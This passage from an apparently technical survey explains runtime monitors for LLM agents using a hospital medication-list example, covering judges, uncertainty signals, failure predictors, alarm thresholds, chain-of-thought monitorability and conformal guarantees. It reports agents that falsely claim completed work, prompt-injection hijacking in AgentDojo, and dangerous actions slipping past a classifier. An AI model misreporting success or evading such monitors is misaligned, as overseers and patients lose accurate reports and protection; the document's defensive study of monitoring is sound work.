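Suppose the hospital adopts two rules: the agent may not send a list before fetching the round notes, and it may not list any drug that the ward chart marks as stopped. A list that includes apixaban passes both, because the agent fetched the notes and the defective link removed the mark from the chart. The first rule would catch an agent that skipped the notes, and a rule on maximum doses would catch most tenfold overdoses.

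### Checks against the outside world

A tool's response does not always match what happened. If the connection times out while the agent is sending the discharge list, the pharmacy may or may not have received it. Sending the list again could create a second prescription.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that checks whether an action worked before retrying it. After a timeout or other unclear response, the software reads the record back and tests whether it shows the intended result. If it does, the software does not repeat the action. If it does not, the software tries again with a key that lets the receiving system recognise a duplicate request. If the test is inconclusive, the software waits and reads the record again, since some systems take time to show a change.

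In a simulation with frequent faults, this check reduced the share of runs with a duplicate action from 72% to 20% when the agent registered customers, and from 76% to 20% when it recorded invoices. The share of registration runs counted as successful rose from 64% to 100%, but runs with duplicates were evidently included, because a fifth of the successful runs still contained one. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The check can fail when it reads an out-of-date record, or when it confirms only that a record exists, not that it is complete.

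Reading the result back can also stop an agent from reporting success too early. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models write code for mechanical parts such as flanges and brackets, then measured the parts with geometry software. When the models submitted their code without running it, 22 of 156 attempts were silent failures, in which the model claimed to be done but the part missed at least one requirement. When the models had to look at measurements of the final part before claiming completion, there were 5 silent failures. The measurements did not include the target values, so the models still had to check the measurements against the specification.

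In a further test, agents received the same measurements but could claim completion without seeing the final version's measurements. They had 14 silent failures, so about half of the improvement came from requiring the last check. The benefit also depends on the model. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking the final state reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on average over 144 matched pairs of runs, but made no difference for a GPT model that already reported its results cautiously.

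A detector can also reject stored facts that have no source, such as the invented allergy check described earlier, if the harness links every entry to the tool call and the record that produced it. Storing these links adds little overhead, but it requires changes to the harness.

Neither method catches the apixaban error, because the pharmacy's copy matches the agent's draft exactly and the entry can be traced to the ward chart. Reading back would catch a list that arrived twice or lost a line in transit. To catch apixaban, the hospital would have to compare the draft with stop orders from a system that does not use the defective link. Each comparison takes only one extra query, but someone has to decide which record to trust when two disagree. No instrument can measure whether a medication list is right, so this task is harder than the one Rodrigues and colleagues had, where software can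 measure a flange exactly.

### A second model as judge

A model judge needs less preparation than rules and read-back checks, which someone has to specify in advance. Developers give a second model the task, the trajectory and a description of what counts as failure. The second model returns a verdict, often with a confidence score and an explanation.

The judge's main advantage is that it can use evidence the agent had but ignored, which existed in most of the failed runs described earlier. It can also interpret free text. If the round notes read "hold apixaban, GI bleed", a judge given both the notes and the draft can detect the conflict, even though no rule covers that wording.

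A judge that sees only the agent's closing message that all drugs have been reconciled has nothing to check that claim against. Even the full trajectory may not be enough. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service runs in which the agent reported success but the database showed otherwise. Advani had five models judge about 300 trajectories under several sets of instructions, and no combination of model and instructions reached an AUROC above 0.65. Confident wording made the judges more likely to accept a run as complete, whatever its outcome. But wording cannot fully explain their poor performance, since they did no better when Advani removed the closing message or all of the agent's own text.

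A much simpler program, which learned the words and word pairs typical of false claims, did better than the language-model judges. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data and takes about a millisecond per trajectory. Advani had identified the false claims partly by searching for phrases in closing messages, which could favour a program that counts words, but hiding the 30 most telling terms hardly changed its score. Unlike a judge, the program needs labelled runs from the same kind of work. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

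*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that some of the missing evidence is in files, databases and other systems that the judge cannot inspect by reading the trajectory. Developers can therefore give the judge tools to inspect these systems. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) compared a judge that read the trajectory with one that could only inspect the system as the agent had left it. To illustrate the difference, they describe an agent that sends a document to the requested mailing list. The trajectory looks harmless, but the list includes an address outside the company.

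Both judges gave a verdict on 127 harmful runs:

| | Harmful runs |
|---|---|
| Both judges caught the harm | 66 |
| Only the judge that inspected the system caught it | 33 |
| Only the judge that read the trajectory caught it | 10 |
| Neither caught it | 18 |

Raising an alarm when either judge reports harm would catch 86% of these cases, compared with 78% for inspection alone and 60% for the trajectory alone. It would also raise more false alarms. On 86 harmless runs from one of the benchmarks, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms and the inspecting judge raised 14. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than combining two separate verdicts. The judge made about half as many queries when it had the trajectory, which suggests that it relied on the agent's record instead of checking.

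Inspection is fairly slow and can be expensive. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1 took about 90 seconds and cost 51 cents per run, while a DeepSeek model took 148 seconds and cost less than 4 cents. At these rates, inspecting the hospital's 100,000 cases a year would cost roughly $51,000 with GPT-4.1 or $3,600 with the DeepSeek model, and a two-minute delay before discharge would hardly matter. However, Setia and colleagues do not recommend continuous use, because of the cost and because verdicts vary between runs. A judge that rereads the trajectory so far after each of 30 steps processes 15.5 times as much text as one that reads it once at the end.

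Some judges also read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming less informative, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue as models become more capable.

If the agent never fetched the round notes, the judge can catch the apixaban error only if it can access the notes itself. Even then, it may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model.

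### Uncertainty signals

Other detectors estimate how confident the model is in its output, most easily by asking it. In tests by Rodrigues and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence averaged 0.99 when it submitted code without running it, but 36% of its parts were correct. Once the agents had to check their measurements, stated confidence became informative for three of the four models. Rodrigues and colleagues also cite a study of software tasks by Kaddour and colleagues, in which agents' predictions of their own success were off by up to 55 percentage points. Reviewing the finished work did not help those agents tell their successes from their failures.

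Developers can instead ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Simply comparing the wording would overstate the disagreement, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model decides. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the *semantic entropy* is:

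H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the ward's notes are ambiguous about a patient's dose of bisoprolol, a heart drug, and the detector asks the model for the dose ten times. Five answers mean 2.5 mg, including one that says "half a 5 mg tablet". Three answers mean 5 mg, and two mean 1.25 mg. The entropy is then:

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10 (about 2.30). If the detector had treated "half a 5 mg tablet" as a separate answer, it would have calculated 1.28. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it would flag the dose for a pharmacist.

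The detector now samples ten answers on whether the patient should keep taking apixaban. If the model ignores the round notes every time, all ten answers are yes and the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model gave the correct answer every time. Entropy depends only on how often each answer appears, not on whether it is true. If three of the ten answers took the notes into account, the entropy would be 0.61 and the detector would flag the drug. The method can therefore catch errors that vary from sample to sample, but not an error that the model makes consistently because of a false record or a mistaken belief.

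Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. The models they tested, including Llama 2, are now old. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that models trained to follow instructions may give similar answers even when they are uncertain, which makes the entropy too low. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the probabilities that a model assigns to individual tokens, because the two signals reveal different errors. Errors that a model repeats with confidence remain hard to identify even with both signals.

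Token probabilities alone seem to be weak evidence about whole agent runs. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four signals based on them, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.66 on one benchmark and 0.58 on another. A separate small model computed the probabilities from the recorded text, so the agents' own probabilities might have been more informative.

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that predicts failure from a model's activations, the large sets of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Developers train the probe on activations from cases with known outcomes. It often just computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts that sum into a probability of failure. In principle, a probe could detect a conflict that is present in the activations but missing from the model's answer.

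A probe's performance depends heavily on its training data. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison had an average AUROC of 0.69 and did worse on types of question outside its training data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested probes and other monitors on repeated runs of the same task. Early in a run, the monitors could barely distinguish attempts that would succeed from those that would fail, with AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55, but they improved later in the run.

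Asking the model to state its confidence takes one short extra answer. Semantic entropy takes about ten answers per question, plus the comparisons between them, so checking each drug on a 12-drug discharge list would take about 120 answers. A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already produced, but the hospital needs access to them.

### Predictors trained on past runs

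A learned predictor detects patterns that preceded failure in earlier runs. It takes the trajectory up to the current step and outputs an alarm or a risk score that it updates as the run continues.

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose between "continue" and "alarm" after every step. An alarm also identifies the step that went wrong and the agent responsible. The team collected about 2,300 runs for training, covering mathematics, coding and open-ended tasks such as web research. Some failures occurred naturally, and several model judges had to agree on the decisive error in each. The team created others by planting an error in a successful run, letting the agents continue and keeping the result only if the run then failed.

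Training had two stages. In the first, the model was given pairs of partial runs that differed by a single step, one ending just before the decisive error and one just after it. The correct answer was "continue" for the shorter run and "alarm" for the longer one, so the model had to learn what the extra step changed. In the second, its reward was higher the closer its alarm came to the decisive error, and it was penalized for alarms on sound runs.

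On test runs from the same collection, AgentForesight identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, identified the exact step in 54.0% and raised false alarms in 43.2%. Training therefore mainly reduced false alarms. AgentForesight's combined score for finding the exact step without naming wrong ones was 66.4 out of 100 overall, 78.9 on coding and 48.7 on open-ended tasks. Medication reconciliation is probably more like the open-ended tasks.

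AgentForesight also did best on Who&When, the outside collection of failed runs described earlier, where it identified the right step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages are hard to compare because they don't fit the same total number of runs, so each probably includes only the runs that the model flagged. If so, a model could score higher by raising fewer alarms, without finding more errors.

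Dream2Discern, from largely the same team, gives a failure score between 0 and 1 at each step. The team wanted harder training examples without collecting more runs. It first tried editing recorded runs and letting the agents continue from the edit. But 85.7% of the continuations from failed runs succeeded, so the old labels no longer applied.

In each round of training, Dream2Discern instead searches for a small, temporary change to the predictor's weights that makes its predictions worse. The predictor then learns to give the right answers despite that change. In use, the predictor runs without these changes and needs one pass through a small language model per step. The detector raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold set in advance from successful runs.

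Dream2Discern, using a model with 8 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the AgentForesight collection. Zhang and colleagues calculated that it would have to flag 32% of successful runs to catch 95% of failures. On StepShield, a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, its AUROC was 0.94, and it would have to flag 53% of successful runs to catch the same share of failures. Without the temporary changes, the same predictor reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the AgentForesight collection, so most of its accuracy came from ordinary training on labelled runs.

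The comparison with model judges was mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of only 0.71 on the AgentForesight collection but 0.96 on StepShield, slightly above Dream2Discern's score. Judges may be better at recognising an unsafe action than at forecasting whether a task will fail. A predictor can also score highly across many different tasks by recognising which tasks are difficult, even if it can't tell which run of a task is going wrong.

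To train a predictor, the hospital would need its own labelled runs. In 2,000 past cases, the agent would have failed about 280 times, but only 14 of those failures would be harmful. Until step 19, the apixaban run looks exactly like a run for a patient who should still be taking the drug, so no predictor could tell them apart. After that, a predictor could raise an alarm if its training data contained similar cases in which the agent ignored the notes. It would more easily detect familiar problems, such as repeated timeouts followed by an unusually short list.

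The table compares the five families in the medication case.

| Family | Input | Output | Main cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and contracts | Proposed action and trajectory | Allow, block or instruct | Writing and revising rules | A list sent without fetching the notes | Apixaban, which the chart no longer marks as stopped |
| Outside checks | External records and the source of each entry | True, false or unknown | Extra queries and a check for each action | A list that arrived twice; an invented allergy check | Apixaban, which matches its source |
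| Model judge | Task, trajectory and sometimes outside records | Verdict and explanation | At least one model call per case | Apixaban, if the judge reads the notes | Apixaban, if it sees only the agent's message |
| Uncertainty signals | Stated confidence, repeated answers or activations | Score | About ten answers per question, or access to activations | An ambiguous dose | Apixaban, if every answer repeats the error |
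| Learned predictor | Trajectory so far | Score or alarm at each step | Labelled past runs | Runs that resemble earlier failures | Apixaban before step 19; new kinds of failure |

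## What detection scores and false alarms mean in use

Several of the detectors described above have AUROCs above 0.9, but much of that performance may reflect differences in task difficulty. Even a detector that recognises failing runs may raise more false alarms than true ones, or raise the true ones too late to prevent harm.

### Difficult tasks and failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the first problem with two coding tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy task nine times and the hard one once. A "detector" could ignore what happened in each run and use the task's failure rate as the risk score, 0.1 for every run of the easy task and 0.9 for every run of the hard one.

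The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The detector correctly ranks the 81 pairs that combine a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one. It gets one pair wrong, the easy task's only failure and the hard task's only success. The other 18 pairs each contain two runs of the same task, which have equal scores, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) ÷ 100, or 0.90, although the detector has no information about any individual run.

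This figure, calculated over all pairs, is the *pooled AUROC*. The *within-task AUROC* uses only pairs from the same task, and here it is 0.5, the same as chance. If *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × across-task AUROC

In the Django example, *w* is 18%. It shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and in the study's main collections it was below 0.07%. Even telling apart runs of the same task perfectly would have added less than 0.001 to the pooled score.

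All these collections contain repeated attempts by the same model at the same task:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Model-task pairs with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591, coding | Three Llama 3 models | 22% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306, coding | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 28% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134, in ten domains | 17 models | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500, coding | Two open models | 35% and 41% |

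On the SWE-agent runs, the team scored each run by how often the same model had failed the same task in its other attempts. This "oracle" uses no information from the run it scores, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.945, at the top of the 0.85 to 0.94 range often reported for published predictors. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC was 0.500, which is chance level.

The oracle has an advantage because it uses past results, which nobody has for a new task. A predictor that used only the task description and the name of the code repository reached a pooled AUROC of about 0.60 on the two largest collections. On LiveClawBench, however, a predictor that used only a difficulty rating and the subject area reached 0.83, while predictors that read the run reached 0.73 to 0.75. Task difficulty can therefore produce a high score, but this does not prove that it produced every high score that has been published.

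Tests of existing detectors provide more direct evidence. EarlyEval, a released system for predicting failure early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. At the end of the run, the pooled AUROC reached 0.77, while the within-task AUROC stayed below 0.58. The low AUROCs of early monitors, about 0.50 to 0.55, are also within-task figures.

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found the same pattern in models solving mathematics problems. A probe that read a model's activations at the fourth token had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them. Bulut also points out that a test with one attempt per problem has no within-problem pairs, so its pooled score cannot show whether a detector recognises failing attempts.

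Knowing which cases are difficult is still useful. Each patient leaves hospital only once, and a detector that flagged everyone on 15 drugs might send the right lists to a pharmacist. But the hospital could count the drugs before the run starts, so a runtime detector is worth using only if it finds failures that such a simple rule would miss.

### Later signals and weaker agents

Signs of failure can become clearer as a run goes on. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. It did not rise on SWE-rebench, where a stronger model did the work. On LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, whose failures were fairly easy to predict, but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, so the link between stronger models and less predictable failures is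 only an association. If it holds, early signs of failure may be even weaker in today's leading agents.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a detector for coding agents that relies on signals from later in a run. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps of a run, which can last up to 100. Its training included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at the same stage, so task difficulty could not explain the difference between them. With a target of 5% false alarms, it caught 23% to 35% of failures across four models.

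Some of the detector's success came from run length, because failing runs tend to be longer. For Qwen3.6-27B, the detector caught 30.5% of failures, while a rule that only counted steps caught 19.8%. For the weakest model, both caught the same share of failures, but the detector stopped runs sooner and saved more computation.

### When early stopping pays

To find out how good a detector must be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 250 coding tasks with a fixed budget of tokens. A simulated detector could stop a run after five turns and leave the remaining tokens for other attempts. The team compared the number of tasks solved this way with the number solved by a method that chose tasks by their estimated chance of success per token and let every run finish.

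Early stopping helped only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The real detector the team tried did not help at any budget. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect detector did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

These thresholds concern saved computation, not prevented harm. A missed failure wastes tokens in the replay, but in the hospital it can lead to a bleeding patient being put back on a blood thinner. A much weaker detector could be worth having there if alarms take little effort to check. The evidence also comes mostly from coding tasks, and the study did not test judges that compare an agent's work with outside records.

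### One threshold instead of all of them

A hospital has to choose one threshold for flagging runs, and AUROC does not show how well the detector works at that threshold. If the risk scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 57% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector with an AUROC of 0.55 catches about 7%, hardly more than the 5% it would catch by flagging runs at random.

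Real detection scores can perform much worse than the bell curves suggest. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested activation probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's result tries to hijack the agent. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. But at the threshold Gao had set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, produced 19% and 20% on new cases. The test was small and used only one 7-billion-parameter model. Each case also covered ten attempts, which gave the monitors more chances to raise a false alarm than a single run would.

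A detector set to avoid false alarms can miss most failures. At its strictest setting, the detector in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), by Seonglae Cho and colleagues, raised no false alarms on SWE-agent runs but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The 86.4% is less impressive if most of the runs failed. In the SWE-agent collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, 83% of runs failed, so a detector that flagged every run would have 83% of its alarms correct.

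### How the failure rate changes the value of an alarm

Suppose the hospital replaces its earlier detector with one that catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of sound runs. The medication agent fails in 14% of its 100,000 cases a year, or 14,000. The detector flags 12,600 of these failures and 4,300 of the 86,000 sound runs. If developers then improve the agent until it fails in only 1% of cases, the same detector raises 900 true alarms and 4,950 false ones.

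| Cases that fail | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 12,600 | 4,300 | 75% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 180 | 4,990 | 3.5% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but when failures are rarer, it raises fewer true alarms and about the same number of false ones. At a 1% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be true.

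A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. At a 1% failure rate, the agent would cause 50 harmful failures a year. If the detector caught 90% of these in time, five would remain, within the hospital's limit of ten. At 20 minutes each, checking all 5,850 alarms would take 1,950 hours, a little over one working year for a pharmacist. This calculation assumes that pharmacists still read each flagged list carefully when more than five in six are sound. At a 14% failure rate, most alarms would be true, but 70 harmful failures would remain.

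This effect is hard to see on coding benchmarks because agents fail so often on them. In the tests by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, a third to a half of all runs failed, and between 70% and 88% of the alarms at the 5% target were correct. If 1% of runs failed, a detector that caught 30.5% of failures and flagged 5% of sound runs would be right in about 6% of its alarms. The word-counting program that Advani tested on customer-service runs falls between these two cases. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false claims of success, and half of its flags were wrong.

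Hospitals already use alarms of this kind. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied software that hundreds of US hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, the software's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. About 3% of the patients developed sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of those patients, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

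### False alarms per step and per run

False alarms at single steps add up over a run. Even if a detector flags only 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, the share of sound 30-step runs it interrupts is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

At the agent's present failure rate, that is about 22,400 sound runs a year. To interrupt only 5% of them, the detector could flag no more than 0.17% of sound steps. Gao gives limits for when false alarms are not independent. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step over 30 steps, the share of sound runs interrupted can be as low as 1%, if the same runs produce all the false alarms, or as high as 30%, if no run has more than one.

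This accumulation may partly explain why general-purpose models make poor step-by-step monitors. In the AgentForesight tests by Zhang and colleagues, these models raised false alarms on 43% to 98% of sound runs, and GPT-4.1 did so on 86%.

The check on individual actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangerous actions in a deployed product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls. A slower second stage, which reviews whatever the filter flags, reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real examples. In a session with 30 checked actions and independent errors, the second stage would reduce the chance of at least one false alarm from 93% to 11%. A false alarm usually leads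 to one retry, because the agent can try another approach. Anthropic notes that even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if each false alarm ended the session. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), one customer reports a blocked action in about 10% of sessions, although some of those blocks were presumably correct.

The choice of unit of evaluation can also change the AUROC. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the same sepsis software at three other hospitals. With one score per hospital stay, its AUROC was 0.86 and it raised six false alarms for every true one. When they evaluated its predictions hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and false alarms rose to 24 for every true one. Muting the software for eight hours after each alarm reduced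 the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later true one.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm that comes after an irreversible action doesn't count toward coverage. If the new detector flags 630 of the agent's 700 harmful failures a year, but a third of those alarms come too late, its coverage is 60%, not 90%, and 280 patients still come to harm. *Lead time* is how long before a failure the alarm comes. When the goal is to prevent harm, it should be measured to the last moment when someone can still act, which may be well before the run ends. A correct alarm 15 minutes before a patient leaves is too late if the pharmacist needs 20 minutes to check the list.

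A correct alarm can achieve little if it comes late, as alarms from an older version of the sepsis software often did. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median lead time of zero minutes in two emergency departments. In half of the sepsis cases with an alarm, the alarm came after the condition had begun. Wong and colleagues measured longer median lead times for the newer version, from 1.9 to 10.3 hours.

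Agent detectors can have the same weakness. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a new detector with older methods on four benchmarks. On three of them, two of the older methods caught 81% to 100% of failed runs, but mostly just before the run ended. The new detector gave earlier warnings. Training it to look further ahead made the warnings earlier still, but it then caught fewer failures on some benchmarks.

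Agents are also slow to detect their own failures. In *BAGEN* (2026), models had to predict during a task whether they could finish within their budget. In runs that failed, they still predicted they could more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth.

Some tests make early detection look better than it is. Evaluators often measure performance after a set share of a run, such as 25%, but nobody can tell when a live run has reached that point because its final length is unknown. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the detector from *Automata from Agent Traces* and obtained an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark, but 0.57 at a fixed number of turns with about the same amount of evidence. The 25% mark reveals the run's final length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

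### What a useful evaluation would report

The hospital could measure within-task discrimination by running the agent several times on each case in a set of old cases. Only cases with at least one success and one failure count. If every case had a 14% chance of failure, ten runs each would produce both outcomes in about 78% of cases. At a 0.2% chance, only 2% of cases would produce both, so the measurement becomes harder as the agent improves.

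Within-task AUROC also leaves out failures that happen in every run of a task. If the defective chart link made the agent list apixaban in all ten runs for a patient, those runs would contribute nothing to the score, even if the detector caught every one. The hospital could test the detector on such faults by running the same patient's case with and without the defect and checking whether its scores distinguish the two.

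Coverage should give more weight to worse harms. Suppose one of seven harmful failures is a fatal bleed with a weight of 50, and the other six are minor harms with a weight of 1 each. A detector that catches only the six minor harms in time has 86% unweighted coverage but only 11% weighted coverage (6/56). The weights are a judgement about how bad each harm is, so the hospital should set them before it sees the results.

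Evaluations should report false alarms per run, at a threshold fixed before the test, along with the failure rate expected in real use. Without that rate, readers can't work out how many alarms will be true. A median lead time is not enough, because half of the alarms give less warning than that. If pharmacists need 20 minutes' warning, the evaluation should report the share of harmful failures flagged at least 20 minutes before the patient leaves.

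## What runtime monitoring can guarantee

A measured coverage of 90% describes a detector's performance on the runs used to test it. A guarantee is a stronger claim about future runs, derived mathematically from stated conditions. A guard can guarantee that certain actions never happen. A calibrated threshold can limit the average rate of undetected failures, and a continuous statistical test can limit the failure rate at every moment of deployment. None of these methods can guarantee that a particular patient's list is right.

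### Rules that a guard can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows which rules a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and can only stop it before a forbidden step. Because such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next, it can enforce a rule only if every violation can be recognised from the steps so far and no later step can undo it. Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*, a narrower use of "safety" than elsewhere in this subject.

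One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if so, block every attempt to send. The rule "no dose above the stated maximum" works the same way. Each time the medication agent tries to send a list, the guard looks up the maximum for every drug and blocks the list if any dose exceeds it. No such overdose can reach the pharmacy, however badly the model performs. Several guards can run together and enforce all of their rules.

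This guarantee has conditions:

- The guard must receive every relevant action. If the agent can also email the pharmacy, a guard on the prescription system will miss those lists.
- The guard must be able to prevent the violation. It can recognise that a list is two hours late, but blocking actions does not stop the clock.
- The agent must not be able to change the guard or the information it receives.

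Even if all these conditions hold, a runtime monitor cannot enforce "the right drug for this patient." If the agent skips the round notes, the apixaban run contains the same steps as a run for a patient who should still take the drug, so a rule about steps must allow both lists or block both. The hospital could block every list that includes apixaban, but this would also withhold the drug from patients who need it.

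A guard of this kind also can't make the agent finish its work. Any unfinished run could still be completed later, so the guard can never tell that the rule "every patient eventually gets a list" has been broken. Schneider's example is a seller who has been paid. The guard can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't force the delivery. A guard that can insert its own actions can enforce somewhat more, for instance by passing an abandoned case to a pharmacist.

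Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that developers use machine learning when they can't program a function directly, so they usually have no complete specification to enforce. The paper proposes statistical guarantees instead.

### A threshold with a promised average

*Conformal risk control*, a method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, can limit how often harmful failures get past a detector, even when no rule describes them. The hospital would apply it as follows:

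1. It collects *n* finished runs, called calibration runs, and pharmacists establish which ended in a harmful failure.
2. It defines a loss for each run at each possible threshold. The loss is 1 if the run ended in a harmful failure and the detector would not have flagged it, and 0 otherwise.
3. It sets a target α for the average loss.
4. It chooses the highest threshold λ, which produces the fewest flags, that satisfies the rule below. If no threshold does, it flags every run.

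(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss of run *i*, and B is the largest possible loss, in this case 1. The expected loss on the next run is then at most α.

The extra B is the largest possible loss, which the rule assigns to the next run because its outcome is not yet known. The argument also requires the calibration runs and the next run to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The next run is then equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 runs, so its expected loss equals their average loss, which the rule keeps at or below α.

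The loss must also never rise when the detector flags more runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. The condition could fail at the hospital if extra flags overloaded the pharmacists and they began to approve lists without reading them.

### Why a strict target needs so many runs

If the detector misses no harmful failure in calibration, the left side of the rule is 1/(*n* + 1). The hospital therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration runs to meet a target of 1 in 10,000, or 19,999 if it wants to allow one miss. With only 5,000 runs, the rule would flag every list, no matter how good the detector is.

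In 9,999 runs, the medication agent would cause about 70 harmful failures. The threshold would have to be low enough to flag all of them, so it would depend on the failure with the lowest risk score. If that failure looked like an ordinary successful run, the detector would have to flag most successful runs too.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. With 9,999 runs and no tied scores, there is a 37% chance (0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹) that the chosen threshold will let through more than 1 harmful failure per 10,000 cases in the long run. Other calibration sets would give stricter thresholds, which bring the average down to the target. To be 95% confident in its own threshold, the hospital would need about 30,000 runs without a miss, as in the zero-failure test described earlier.

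Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this variation when they used the method to outline growths in images of the gut. They set a target of missing 10% of each growth's area and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, they missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the target.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over patients. Suppose dialysis patients make up 2% of discharges and 1 in 200 of them suffers an undetected harmful failure, while nobody else does. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, so the hospital meets its target, but dialysis patients face 50 times the guaranteed risk.

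### Whole runs instead of single steps

If each of the 30 steps is guaranteed to have at most 1 undetected error in 10,000, adding those limits guarantees only that the run has at most 30 in 10,000. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) adds the limits because the result holds however the errors depend on one another. To guarantee at most 1 in 10,000 per run this way, the hospital would have to guarantee at most 1 in 300,000 per step, and conformal risk control would need at least 299,999 calibration runs.

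Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, avoid this by calibrating on whole runs. They combine the risk scores S₁ to S_T of a run's steps into one score:

run score = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T)

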